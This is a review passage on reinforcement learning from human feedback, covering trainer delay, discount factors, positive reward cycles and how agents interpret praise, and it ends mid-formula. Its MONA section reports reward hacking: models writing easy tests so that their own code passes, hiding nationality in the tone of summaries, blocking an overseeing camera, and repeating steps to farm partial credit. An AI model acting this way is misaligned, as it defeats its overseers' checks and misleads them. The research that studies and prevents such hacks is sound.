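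The delay in Bowling was thus mostly time the judge spent waiting to see the result. It depends on how long a ball takes to roll down the lane, so a reaction-time study could not have predicted it. A wider window allows for the wait but assigns credit less precisely. At 20 steps per second, a window of 3.8 seconds covers 76 steps, of which perhaps two determined the result. If the result took an hour instead of four seconds, a window long enough to cover the wait would leave the full credit assignment problem unsolved.

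### Fixed offsets, slower agents and clicks

A simpler remedy is to assume a constant delay and pair each signal with the action that came that long before it. COACH, an algorithm that treats feedback as an advantage, does this and adds an eligibility trace so that earlier actions also get some credit. In Mountain Car, an offset of two steps and a trace that halves at each step would give the latest steps, most recent first, weights of 0, 0, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. The right offset depends on the task and the trainer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports that the original COACH experiments used an offset of six steps, or 0.2 seconds, while its own version for Minecraft used one step of just over a second.

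*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) uses an interface that makes a fixed delay more plausible. The trainer keeps a mouse pointer over a scale and moves it up or down as the agent's behaviour gets better or worse, so the agent receives a rating at every step. A constant delay suits this continuous adjustment better than it suits a trainer who waits for an outcome, such as bowling pins falling, before giving a rating. The researchers noted that previous studies disagreed about the length of the delay, and used one constant for all their tasks. Fifty people trained agents for 10 minutes each, and the success rate rose by up to 30% over reinforcement learning without human feedback, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the delay setting.

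Another option is to slow the agent down. From experience and studies of response times, Knox and Stone judge that trainers can label each action if steps are several seconds apart, but not if there are several steps per second. Slowing down a simulation may change the nature of the task, and a real helicopter can't fly in slow motion. In 2016, Bei Peng and colleagues had a virtual agent slow down only where it was uncertain, which encouraged trainers to give more explicit feedback there.

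Judges can also evaluate a recording later. They then don't need to react quickly, but their feedback still lags if they give it while the recording plays. In *Feedback Manipulation Regularization*, Poole and Lee (2026) had a person evaluate replays of a simulated navigation task, and still used a 600-millisecond window to assign each response to earlier states.

Animal trainers face a different delay, because food takes time to deliver. *how clicker training works* (2016) reports that delayed consequences slow an animal's learning, and that laboratory studies have reduced this effect by presenting, during the delay, a signal that predicts the consequence. A clicker, a small device that makes a short, sharp sound, can provide such a signal. *Function matters* explains that the trainer typically clicks immediately after the desired behaviour and before delivering the reward. Temporal-difference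 learning offers one explanation of why this could work. Once the animal has learned that a click leads to food, the click has a high value, so the action just before it gets credit immediately.

Kaplan, Oudeyer and colleagues (2002) borrowed the technique from animal training to teach AIBO, Sony's four-legged robot, unusual behaviours and sequences of actions. A patent for this kind of training, the European Patent Office's *autonomous robot* (2006), breaks "dig" into smaller steps, such as sitting and then saying hello. The click or its equivalent guides the robot through these steps, and the main reward comes only when it digs. Blumberg and colleagues (2002), in *Integrated learning for interactive synthetic characters*, also drew on animal training, and their simulated dog learned to associate sequences of actions with spoken cues. Knox and Stone point out that neither project measured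 performance against an explicit standard, so it is hard to tell how much the clicks helped.

An animal trainer's click fills the delay between the action and the food, but the trainer still has to react before clicking. A click would therefore add little when the reward is itself a keypress, which reaches a program almost instantly. The benefit is uncertain even for animals. When trainers taught dogs a new behaviour using a clicker with one group, a spoken word with another and food alone with a third, all three groups learned equally well.

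### Supervisors who intervene late

In recent robotics work, a human supervisor often has the robot's controls instead of an approval button. The supervisor takes over when the robot goes wrong, which shows it what to do and implies that something it did earlier was bad. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, found that people supervising simulated cars sometimes didn't react in time. Sometimes they saw a slow mistake developing and waited to see whether the car would recover, and in some cases they took over too late to prevent a crash.

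A learning system learns less useful behavior when its supervisor intervenes late. If the supervisor takes over just before a car hits a tree, the car learns how to avoid trees but not how to stay on the road. To measure the effect of delay, Zhu and colleagues used a simulated humanoid robot with a program as its supervisor. Given equal amounts of data, the same learning method scored 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long ones.

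For the cars, the researchers asked supervisors to label each intervention from 1, for a minor mistake, to 4, for a crash they could not prevent. Their method, LfDI, uses these labels to learn which driving is bad. It assumes that a stretch of driving that led to an intervention was worse than one that didn't, as long as the supervisor was at least as tolerant in the first case as in the second. It draws no conclusion if a strict supervisor intervened in one stretch and a lax one did not intervene in the other.

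The table shows results on a simulated highway, where a drive ended early if the car crashed or left the road.

| Training method | Drives that ended early | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the supervisor's actions only | 85% | 510 |
| Also treat moments just before an intervention as bad | 100% | 130 |
| LfDI | 34% | 928 |
| LfDI with inaccurate delay labels | 58% | 706 |
| LfDI without extra unsupervised drives | 50% | 833 |

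The second method assumes prompt interventions, so it can treat the start of a slow error as good driving. Extending its window to 30 steps and treating everything inside as bad also worked poorly, because the window included good driving. LfDI's advantage was smaller at a roundabout, where 24% of its drives ended early, compared with 36% when the car only copied the supervisor, and at an intersection, where the figures were 40% and 45%. LfDI also requires supervisors to report their own lateness, though they can do so after all the driving is over.

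The timing of a person's intervention can be informative. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, studied people who grasp a robot arm and guide it to the right place. They trained a model to predict when a person will step in, given the arm's motion and its intended goal, then used it in reverse to infer the goal. Suppose an arm is heading for the left of two bins, and each bin is initially equally likely to be the goal. If the model gives a 5% chance of a correction at that moment when the goal is the left bin, and a 40% chance when it is the right bin, a correction makes the right bin about 89% likely. Timing helped the researchers identify the goal from the start of a correction, but it made their estimate only a little more precise once they knew where the person let go.

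The delay may also change as the agent improves. Zhu and colleagues expect supervisors to trust a better policy and wait longer, and they raise the target delay over time in their experiments. Wang and colleagues, however, report from their earlier work that people tend to intervene sooner, sometimes unnecessarily, when a robot seems more competent. A delay setting that fits early training may therefore be too short or too long later, and which of these happens may depend on the task.

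## How far ahead an agent should look when people give the reward

Once an agent has matched a trainer's signal to an action, it still needs a discount factor. TAMER's agent is myopic, with γ = 0. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) were the first to point out that other researchers had also chosen relatively low discount factors for agents that learned from human trainers. Designers rarely set γ below 0.9 with programmed rewards, but for these agents they had used 0.7, 0.75 and 0.9. One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted only five milliseconds, so a reward one second away kept 13% of its value. Knox and Stone got three of the figures by writing to other researchers.

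The pattern is odd because a trainer usually cares about the end result. Knox and Stone attribute it to people giving too much praise for a far-sighted agent to learn from them safely.

### Praise for going in circles

In a 2008 study by Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal, people trained an agent to do a simulated cooking task. In the first quarter of the session, when the agent was generally at its worst, 16 of the 18 trainers gave more rewards than punishments. Knox and Stone checked the records of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents, 27 on Tetris and 19 on Mountain Car. Of these trainers, 45 gave more praise than punishment and one gave equal amounts. The 45 included the trainers of all eight Tetris agents that couldn't clear even ten lines a game.

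Suppose that a trainer's reactions average +0.5 per step wherever the agent goes, and that reaching the goal brings a single reward of 10 and ends the episode. An agent that goes in circles forever has a return of

0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + … = 0.5 / (1 − γ)

| Discount factor | Return from circling forever | Return from finishing now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 1.67 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 10 |
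| 0.95 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 10 |
| 1 | no limit | 10 |

Above γ = 0.95, the best policy is never to finish. This threshold is the same at any distance from the goal, because the agent earns 0.5 a step whether it circles or moves toward the goal. At γ = 0.99, the trainer would have to give more than 50 for the last step to make finishing worthwhile, and at γ = 1, no finite reward would be enough.

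This is the positive reward cycle that the simulated bicycle got stuck in. Knox and Stone call it a "positive circuit". A trainer can create one even while punishing mistakes. If each step forward gets +1 and each step back gets −0.5, an agent that steps forward and then back still gains 0.5.

Knox and Stone first tested the idea using recorded feedback from 19 people who had trained Mountain Car agents. They built a model of each trainer's feedback, then used its predictions as the reward for new agents with 15 discount factors (γ) from 0 to 1. Each agent made 4,000 attempts of up to 400 steps. At γ = 1, the car never reached the top in the last 500 attempts with any of the 19 trainer models. The same happened with 18 of the models at γ = 0.99.

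The agents at γ = 1 did learn to collect more predicted praise per attempt than those at γ = 0, and this held for every trainer model. But they typically did well at the task at first and then got much worse with further training. Knox and Stone watched five of them, and all five were going in circles. However, the 19 trainers had given their feedback to a myopic agent, and they might have trained a far-sighted one differently.

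### VI-TAMER and the live trainers

To find out, Knox and Stone needed an agent that could look ahead while a person was training it. They built VI-TAMER, which learns the same model of the trainer's reactions as TAMER, Ĥ(s, a), but also has a map of where each action leads. Every 20 milliseconds, it goes through all the states and updates the value of each:

V(s) ← the highest, over all actions a, of Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′)

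This procedure is called *value iteration*, which is what "VI" stands for. The agent then takes the action with the highest total. When γ = 0, the second term disappears, leaving TAMER's rule. The agent makes about 40 of these sweeps per step and adapts to a change in the trainer's reactions within a few steps, so slow learning is unlikely to explain a failure.

The task was a maze of 30 cells in which the shortest route to the goal took 19 moves. Knox and Stone recruited trainers online and asked them to teach a robot to find water as fast as possible, using one key for reward (+1) and another for punishment (−1). A session ended after the robot reached the goal five times or took 300 steps. After exclusions, 10 trainers remained at γ = 0, 8 at 0.7, 10 at 0.9, 7 at 0.99 and 7 at 1.

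Success fell as γ rose. The group sizes and reported test results imply that all 10 myopic agents reached the goal five times, compared with 7 of 8 at γ = 0.7, 5 of 10 at γ = 0.9 and 1 of 7 at γ = 1. The difference from the myopic agents was significant at γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03) and γ = 1 (p = 0.0006), but not at γ = 0.7 (p = 0.44). These p-values come from Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups.

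Of the 42 trainers, 35 (83%) had created at least one positive reward cycle by the end. (The article's preview gives 86.6%, which doesn't match its count.) These 35 included all ten trainers of the myopic agents. Myopic agents don't add up future rewards, so the cycles did no harm, and the agents reached the goal every time.

Within each group, every agent that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of praise to punishment than any agent that did. Some trainers seem to have adapted by punishing more. At γ = 0.99 and above, most gave more punishment than praise, and one trainer in the 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key worked. But half of the trainers who mostly punished still created a positive cycle.

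A designer could remove the cycles by making every reward negative. Knox and Stone rejected this because it assumes that every way of ending the task is a success. An agent that receives negative reward at each step will head for the nearest ending, even if that ending is a failure, such as falling into a pit.

### A task that never ends

They solved this by removing the ending. When the robot reached the goal, it went straight back to the start, and rewards from the next run counted towards the current run's return. In the example above, finishing is now better at any γ between 0 and 1, because both routes earn 0.5 a step but the one through the goal also earns 10 on every lap.

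If a trainer adds the same amount *c* to every reward in an endless task, the return of every policy rises by *c* / (1 − γ), so their ranking stays the same. In a task that ends, the extra reward favours whichever policy takes longest. Making the task endless only corrects for generosity that is spread evenly, though. If a trainer praises a detour more per step than a lap through the goal, the detour is still the better policy.

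Knox and Stone repeated the maze study with 20 to 23 trainers per group. Success no longer declined as γ rose, except at γ = 1. That value is a poor choice for an endless task because it can make returns infinite. The number of agents that fully succeeded was 14 of 20 at γ = 0.9, 19 of 23 at 0.99 and 12 of 23 at 1. Even the difference between 0.99 and 1 fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). Knox and Stone describe this as the first time people consistently succeeded in training a far-sighted agent with live reward.

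### Telling the agent every step, or telling it the goal

Myopic agents did about as well in the endless maze, so the case for looking ahead rests on what the trainer can communicate. A myopic agent needs approval or disapproval for each move, while a far-sighted agent can learn from a reward that describes only the goal. For example, if the task ends and γ = 1, a reward of 0 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other step makes the shortest route best. The agent may then find a route the trainer didn't know about.

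Knox and Stone changed the problem to test whether the agents that had succeeded in training had learned anything about the goal. First, they started each agent from ten cells off the best route. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 agents reached the goal from all ten, and agents with lower discount factors did so less often. Then they blocked the best route two cells below the goal. At γ = 0.99, 9 of 19 agents found another way, compared with 1 of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values.

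The second result is more convincing because the agents in the first test may have differed in how often they visited those cells during training. But more than half of the agents at γ = 0.99 still got stuck behind the obstacle. People who can react to every step seem to give mostly step-by-step approval, and an agent can learn only part of the goal from that.

### Where the problem returned

VI-TAMER can update every cell in the maze because there are only 30. In a task with billions of states, an agent has to focus on some of them, and common algorithms mostly update states near the agent's current one. Knox and Stone built a version of VI-TAMER that does the same by examining possible 40-step paths from the robot's position. In the endless maze at γ = 0.99, this version took 272 steps on average to first reach the goal, while the original took 93.

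They suspect that praise was again responsible. All values start at 0, and praise raises the values of cells near the ones the robot has visited. Familiar cells then have higher values than unexplored ones, so the robot stays among them. The trainer therefore never gets a chance to encourage it near the goal.

For this agent, removing the ending made no significant difference to success in the maze. It helped more in Mountain Car, where Knox and Stone reused the recordings of the 19 trainers with an algorithm that also favours nearby states. Removing the ending improved performance at every γ from 0.3 upwards, by 153 steps per attempt at γ = 0.99. But performance was best at γ = 0.7 and still fell steeply above 0.9.

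In their last experiment, Knox and Stone added a pit that was closer to the start than the goal was. When the pit and the goal both ended the episode, the original VI-TAMER reached the goal ten times less often than the version that updates only nearby states (p = 0.04). They think the second version, being a weaker planner, was less likely to find the positive cycles. An agent that is worse at maximising a badly chosen objective can do better at the task.

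Knox and Stone recommended myopic learning for practical applications and, for research, far-sighted learning in endless tasks. They acknowledged that different keys, instructions or tasks could change the results. The case for a low γ is strongest where a task ends at a goal and the trainer can judge every step.

### Discounting in language models

Language models can also learn to earn reward without finishing the task. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained mathematics models on a score for each step before introducing the PURE method in *Stop Summation*. The scores came from a reward model that had learned from human judgments of individual steps. In one solution, the first three steps set out an approach and scored well, while several later steps contained errors and scored badly. Training on the sum of the scores made the opening steps more probable and the incorrect steps less probable.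 A model trained this way learned to write the opening without ever solving the problem.

Other papers report more literal cycles. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), the reward rose quickly, but answers became long and repetitive and performance fell. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes models that "farm" partial credit by repeating early steps. It deducts 0.3 from an answer that goes in circles without reaching the correct result.

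Chatbot training largely avoids the problem between replies, because the model usually learns to maximise the rating of each reply, whatever happens later in the conversation. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) points out that this sets γ to 0. That would be hard to justify if the ratings were ordinary rewards, since a good reply can make later replies better.

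Some researchers argue that an agent can consider only the immediate reward if people are judging how far each action falls short of the best one available. The best action in every state then scores 0, and every worse action scores less than 0. An agent that always chooses the best action can therefore expect a total of 0 from any state onwards, whatever the discount factor. Future scores don't change which action is best, so the agent can take the one with the highest immediate score.

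This holds only for exact scores. If a learned model scores the best actions around some loop slightly above 0, a far-sighted agent can again earn a positive total by repeating the loop. A myopic agent still takes the highest-scoring action. It may also be impossible to tell from the comparisons how far ahead the judges were looking. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) shows that if people choose between single steps by their immediate reward, as the usual model assumes, the discount factor has no effect on their choices.

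### Letting the overseer look ahead

A myopic agent can carry out a long plan if the person who rewards it does the planning. A checkers trainer who punishes a move because of where it leads is already doing this. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed the idea into a safety method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In each state, training favours the action with the highest

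immediate reward + approval

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. No later reward counts.

MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high return from an undesired plan that needs at least two steps to work. The overseer may not recognise such a plan. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the first step gets credit for the reward it later makes possible, even if nobody understood its purpose. In MONA, the first step gets credit only if it brings an immediate reward or seemed useful to the overseer.

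Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial settings. In the main comparisons, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

In the first setting, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, which poor code could pass. Under MONA, its measured rewards were lower, but its code did better on tests it never saw.

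In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application and then made a decision using only the summary. It was supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality, even though nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary training produced summaries that conveyed nationality through their tone without mentioning it. With MONA, the decisions didn't depend on nationality and were close to 70% accurate.

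The third setting was a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, and the camera would then end the episode. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes. MONA prevented this. Farquhar and colleagues also tried intermediate versions that counted rewards a fixed number of steps ahead. Looking further ahead made this hack more likely, but when the overseer's approval was inaccurate, the agent had to look some way ahead to do the task at all.

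### What MONA gives up

The overseer must judge an action without seeing how it turned out. Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when approval does depend on the outcome, by having a second, fixed model make the loan decision and using the result as approval for the summary. The first model again learned to pass on nationality through the tone of the summary, even though its training was myopic. This requirement would rule out the method in *CollabLLM* (2025), which rewards a chatbot's reply according to simulations of the rest of the conversation.

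This restriction also rules out good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues expected MONA to earn less measured reward than ordinary training, almost by definition. They advised against using it on the systems of early 2025 and intended it for future systems whose plans people can't reliably evaluate.

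MONA also does nothing to prevent cheating in a single step. A model can still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected output, or give an answer that flatters the overseer. The researchers argue that such tricks are easier to detect if each step is small enough to evaluate and can't do much damage.

A reader of *MONA managed myopia with approval feedback* objected that an agent trained with this method to use a computer might learn actions that impress the overseer but accomplish nothing. One of the researchers replied that the overseer sees what has happened so far, so if they mistakenly approve a click on the wrong link, they should next approve going back. The agent could be inefficient, but not useless. This answer works for mistakes that soon become visible, but less well for actions whose effects take a long time to appear.

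The same post says there are no guarantees. Each step of a harmful plan might look best to the overseer at the time. A capable model might also plan ahead for other reasons, although the training gives it no incentive to. A follow-up, *MONA three month later*, reports that MONA could remove a hack that an agent had already learned in the camera setting. The follow-up also notes that ordinary chatbot training resembles MONA, since it too maximises human approval of one reply at a time.

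Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, revisited the camera setting. In the original researchers' released data, agents hacked in 91.5% of cases with ordinary training. With MONA, they never hacked and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time, but that version of MONA had a perfect overseer. Heath replaced the overseer with models that had learned to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to the hack. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time and mostly failed at it altogether. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that rarely pushes one box into the hole is unlikely to push in two, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that a learned overseer is safe.

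## What people mean by praise and blame

VI-TAMER's far-sighted agents went in circles because they treated a trainer's "good" as a reward to collect. An agent can interpret "good" in other ways, and its interpretation can determine whether the agent ever finishes the task.

### Four readings of "good"

Designers of learning agents have read a trainer's approval as:

- a reward, which the agent should collect as much of as possible
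- a value, which estimates how good the action is in the long run
- an advantage, which compares the action with what the agent usually does
- a message that the action was correct

Zhang and colleagues sort methods into two groups, by whether the feedback is reward-like or value-like. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021), a paper on teaching robots to handle objects, draws finer distinctions. It notes that TAMER treats feedback as a value, COACH as an advantage, and a method called policy shaping as a label for whether the action was the best one.

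To compare the four, we place the corridor robot in cell 4, next to the charger, where it can back away to cell 3, creep to the charger or drive to it. The trainer wants it to drive. In the first run the robot backs away, comes forward again and creeps to the charger. In the next three runs it drives straight there.

| Run | Move | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Back away from cell 4 | −0.5 |
| 1 | Come forward from cell 3 | +1 |
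| 1 | Creep from cell 4 | +0.6 |
| 2 | Drive from cell 4 | +1 |
| 3 | Drive from cell 4 | +0.4 |
| 4 | Drive from cell 4 | +0.2 |

The trainer praised the robot for creeping because that was better than backing away, and gave it less praise each time it drove because it seemed to have learned what to do.

If the robot treats the feedback as reward and has a discount factor of 0.9, it never docks again, because backing away and coming forward forever has a discounted return of 2.1, compared with 0.6 for the best way of finishing.

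If the robot treats the feedback as value, it averages the signals as if each one measured the same fixed quantity. Creeping averages 0.6 and driving only 0.53, because the trainer became less enthusiastic about driving, so the robot creeps even though driving is the best move.

If the robot treats the feedback as advantage, even faint praise makes it more likely to repeat the action. A simple version adds up the signals for each move, which gives −0.5 for backing away, 0.6 for creeping and 1.6 for driving. It then chooses each move with probability proportional to e raised to that total. The robot drives 67% of the time, creeps 25% and backs away 8%.

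If the robot treats the feedback as a message, it works out which move the trainer probably has in mind. One such calculation, explained below, gives an 87% probability that this move is driving, so the robot always drives.

The trainer in this example was invented to separate the four robots. Real trainers may behave differently.

### Rewards for things the agent has not done

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The kitchen had about 10,000 states. Teachers could send a reward between −1 and 1 at any time, and could click on an object to show what the reward was about. Sophie's learning algorithm ignored the choice of object and treated every signal as an ordinary reward. All but one teacher succeeded.

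On average, 69.8% of a teacher's rewards were positive. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to encourage the robot, or may have given up on punishment because Sophie didn't visibly react to it. Praise meant as encouragement doesn't fit any of the four readings, because it isn't about a particular action.

Many teachers also used rewards to suggest what Sophie should do next. Eight of the 18 gave fewer than half of their object rewards for the object Sophie had last used. The clearest case was praise for an empty bowl or baking tray on the shelf in front of Sophie. Leaving these objects there was not a step in baking a cake, so the teachers must have meant that Sophie should use them next. Fifteen of the 18 gave such rewards, although their instructions had described the signals as feedback.

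Thomaz and colleagues call these *anticipatory rewards*. If Sophie has just turned towards the shelf when the teacher clicks "good" on the bowl, the algorithm credits the turn. All four readings lead to this mistake, because they assume that feedback is about something the agent has already done. The dog owner who shouts "No!" before the dog reaches the cupcake creates the same problem with a punishment. Thomaz and colleagues proposed giving teachers a separate button for guidance. Being able to click on objects may have encouraged people to point, so the figure of 15 in 18 might not apply to a trainer with two keys.

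### The same step after good and bad behaviour

The advantage reading makes a distinctive prediction about trainers. Suppose that backing away is worth 2 in the long run, creeping 6 and driving 10. Each action's advantage then depends on the robot's habits:

| What the robot almost always does | Back away | Creep | Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back away | 0 | +4 | +8 |
| Creep | −4 | 0 | +4 |
| Drive | −8 | −4 | 0 |

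A trainer who gives advantages should praise creeping in a robot that usually backs away and scold it in one that usually drives. Feedback that changes with the learner's habits is *policy-dependent*. If people were reporting a fixed value, or whether the action was correct, they would always respond to creeping the same way.

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this with people recruited online, who trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow tile as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. The researchers told them that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them what each meant. A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles, an alright dog took an unnecessary detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

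The dog ran the course three times. In the first two runs it behaved as described, and in the third it always took the detour. Participants responded to every step on a scale from −50, labeled as a mild electric shock, to +50, labeled as treats. The researchers compared responses to the first step of the third run, which was the same for everyone.

| Earlier behaviour | Mean response | Median response |
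|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People responded significantly more favourably after bad behaviour than after alright or good behaviour, which is good evidence that feedback depends on what the trainer has seen before. The result fits the advantage reading less closely than the change of sign suggests. The alright dog always took the detour, so for that dog the detour's advantage was zero, yet it drew the harshest average response. The researchers had scripted the dog's moves, so some participants may have been annoyed that it had ignored their earlier scolding. The positive response after bad behaviour was also only just significant, in a one-sided test.

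*Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposes another kind of advantage, which compares an action with the one the agent currently rates best. Praise then means an advantage of zero, because no other action is rated higher. A trainer who gave feedback this way and knew that driving was better would never praise creeping, so this definition poorly describes the people who praised the detour.

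### COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues built the advantage reading into COACH, short for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". The trainer takes the place of the critic, and the agent learns directly from the trainer's signal:

change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ (theta) stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, α is the step size and f is the trainer's feedback. The policy's probability of taking action a in state s is π(s, a), and ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that raises that probability fastest. Praise moves θ in that direction and blame moves it the opposite way. Dividing by π(s, a) stops the agent from favouring an action merely because it already takes that action often.

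A theorem by Sutton and colleagues shows that if f equals the action's value under the current policy, these updates raise the expected return on average. Subtracting the same number from the values of all the actions in a state does not change the average update, because the actions' probabilities always add up to 1, so a rise in one requires a fall in others. Subtracting the state's value turns each action's value into its advantage. COACH therefore settles on a policy that no small change can improve, provided the trainer's feedback equals the advantage.

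That condition is hard to meet. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer would have to "peer inside" the learner to know its policy, and in practice has to estimate the policy from the learner's behaviour.

The same definition implies that praise should fade as the agent learns. The value of a state is the average of its actions' values, weighted by how often the agent takes each one. As the agent settles on one action, the average approaches that action's value and the action's advantage shrinks to zero. If driving is worth 10, creeping is worth 6 and the robot never backs away, driving has an advantage of 3.6 when the robot drives 10% of the time, 2 at 50% and 0.4 at 90%. A trainer can therefore gradually stop praising a habit without teaching a COACH agent to drop it.

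MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The trainer, one of the researchers, taught it five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. In one of the two behaviours that combined simpler skills, the robot first learned to follow a pink ball, and the trainer used the ball to lead it to a cylinder. A reward of +4 then reinforced the whole journey. The eligibility trace for that reward faded so slowly that an action from two minutes earlier still kept about 70% of its credit. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

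TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but neither of the combined ones, and it tended to forget earlier lessons. In one test, the researchers used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, and then taught it to move forward when it saw the cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded this once, and the robot then moved forward. That single reward was much less than the earlier total, so it lowered the robot's estimate for staying still. The invented robot that learned to creep had the same problem.

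These tests show what COACH makes possible but not how well it suits ordinary trainers, because the only trainer knew the algorithm and used the strategies it was designed to support. Arumugam and colleagues also acted as their own trainers when they extended COACH to Minecraft. Their version learned two tasks from fewer than 100 signals each, and they gave less feedback as it improved. The original COACH did poorly in Minecraft. It sometimes gave one action such a high probability that no amount of feedback could change its behavior. The new version prevents this by keeping the actions' probabilities closer together.

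### Teachers who make loops pay

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, used positive reward cycles to test what teachers mean by their feedback. A teacher who expects the learner to maximise reward should avoid creating such a cycle, or remove it once the learner exploits it, but a teacher who is only marking moves as right or wrong has no reason to do either.

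In the task, a virtual dog had to cross a grid of nine tiles from the bottom left corner to a house at the top right, staying on a path and out of the garden. In the first experiment, 39 people judged every possible move, each made by a different dog. They responded on a scale that ran, in order, from a mild shock to scolding, nothing, praise and treats.

Of the 39 teachers, 36 created at least one positive reward cycle. Whether a cycle's total reward is positive depends on how many praises make up for a shock, so the researchers also asked each teacher which sequences of feedback a dog would like. For example, 25 of the 39 thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by two praises to nothing. The figure of 36 therefore doesn't depend on the researchers' own weighting of shocks against praise.

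People seem to use a biscuit in much the same way as a kind word. The earlier experiment put both on one scale, which could have confused people because a biscuit is a natural reward and "good dog" is a natural message. Ho and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 80 new teachers. Half could give only physical feedback, from a shock or a tap to a rub or a biscuit, and 36 of those 40 produced a positive cycle. The other half could only scold or praise, and 35 of those 40 produced one.

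Because judging 24 unrelated dogs is an unusual way to teach, the next two experiments gave each teacher a single dog whose scripted behaviour improved. After several consecutive days of perfect performance, the dog walked three steps along the path and returned to the start through the garden. Each response could range from −1 to +1. This loop earned an average of 0.67 after two perfect days and 0.19 after seven, and the latter was not significantly different from zero.

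Praise for correct steps also faded, as the advantage reading predicts, but it didn't disappear. After seven perfect days, each correct step before the final one still earned about 0.43. The exact advantage would have been zero, because a dog that always takes the right step does no better than usual by taking it again. If people had been marking moves as correct, they would have had no reason to reduce their praise, so their behaviour fell between the two predictions.

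The teachers were good at tracking the dog's ability, which COACH requires. Their ratings correlated with its scripted ability at an average of 0.95 and 0.93 in the two experiments. They were worse at judging how much the dog had improved since the previous day, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.49.

### Teaching learners that respond

A scripted dog can't exploit a mistake in the feedback it gets, so in three further experiments Ho and colleagues had 540 people teach programs that learned from their feedback. Four kinds of program maximised reward, and two treated feedback as messages. Each person taught one program for ten simulated days of up to ten steps each.

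People taught all six kinds of learner to stay on the path, but only those with message learners could reliably teach the whole task. The reward maximisers tended to walk back and forth on the path, collecting praise without entering the house. This happened whether or not the dogs made random moves, and when the learner was a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without crossing a white carpet.

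The reward maximisers could learn the task. A simulated teacher taught all six kinds by giving a large reward for reaching the house and punishing wrong turns. Human teachers didn't find that solution. They reduced their praise no more for reward maximisers than for message learners, and in one experiment they gave more praise to the reward maximisers that could plan ahead, which were the best at exploiting praise.

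These experiments are strong evidence that people don't naturally design rewards for a maximiser. They are weaker evidence for the message reading, because a teacher who reported long-run values would also praise most steps along the path. In all three experiments, teachers gave more praise for correct steps closer to the house. That fits the value reading better, because an action is worth more when less of the journey remains, whereas a correct move is equally correct anywhere on the path.

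Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, argue on theoretical grounds for the value reading in human learners. A mentor praises a student for short, clear sentences, and the student keeps writing that way after graduating, when the praise has stopped. A student who wrote clearly only to earn praise would have no reason to continue, but one who took the praise as information about good writing would. The student might also have come to enjoy clear sentences for their own sake, which the paper treats as a separate way of learning from a teacher.

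Treating feedback as reward can still work. MacGlashan and colleagues mention a prosthetic arm controller that learned this way, and a program in an online chat room that had some success but had difficulty as its users gave less feedback over time.

### Inferring the intended policy

The message learners used Bayesian inference, a method of updating probabilities as evidence arrives. They started with a list of policies that the teacher might have in mind and updated each one's probability after every response:

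P(policy | feedback so far) ∝ P(policy) × P(f₁ | policy) × P(f₂ | policy) × …

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(policy) is the probability before any feedback, and each later term is the probability that the teacher would give that response to the learner's action if this policy were the intended one. Ho and colleagues used these formulas for a response f between −1 and 1:

P(f | action correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βf))

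P(f | action incorrect) = 1 / (1 + e^(βf))

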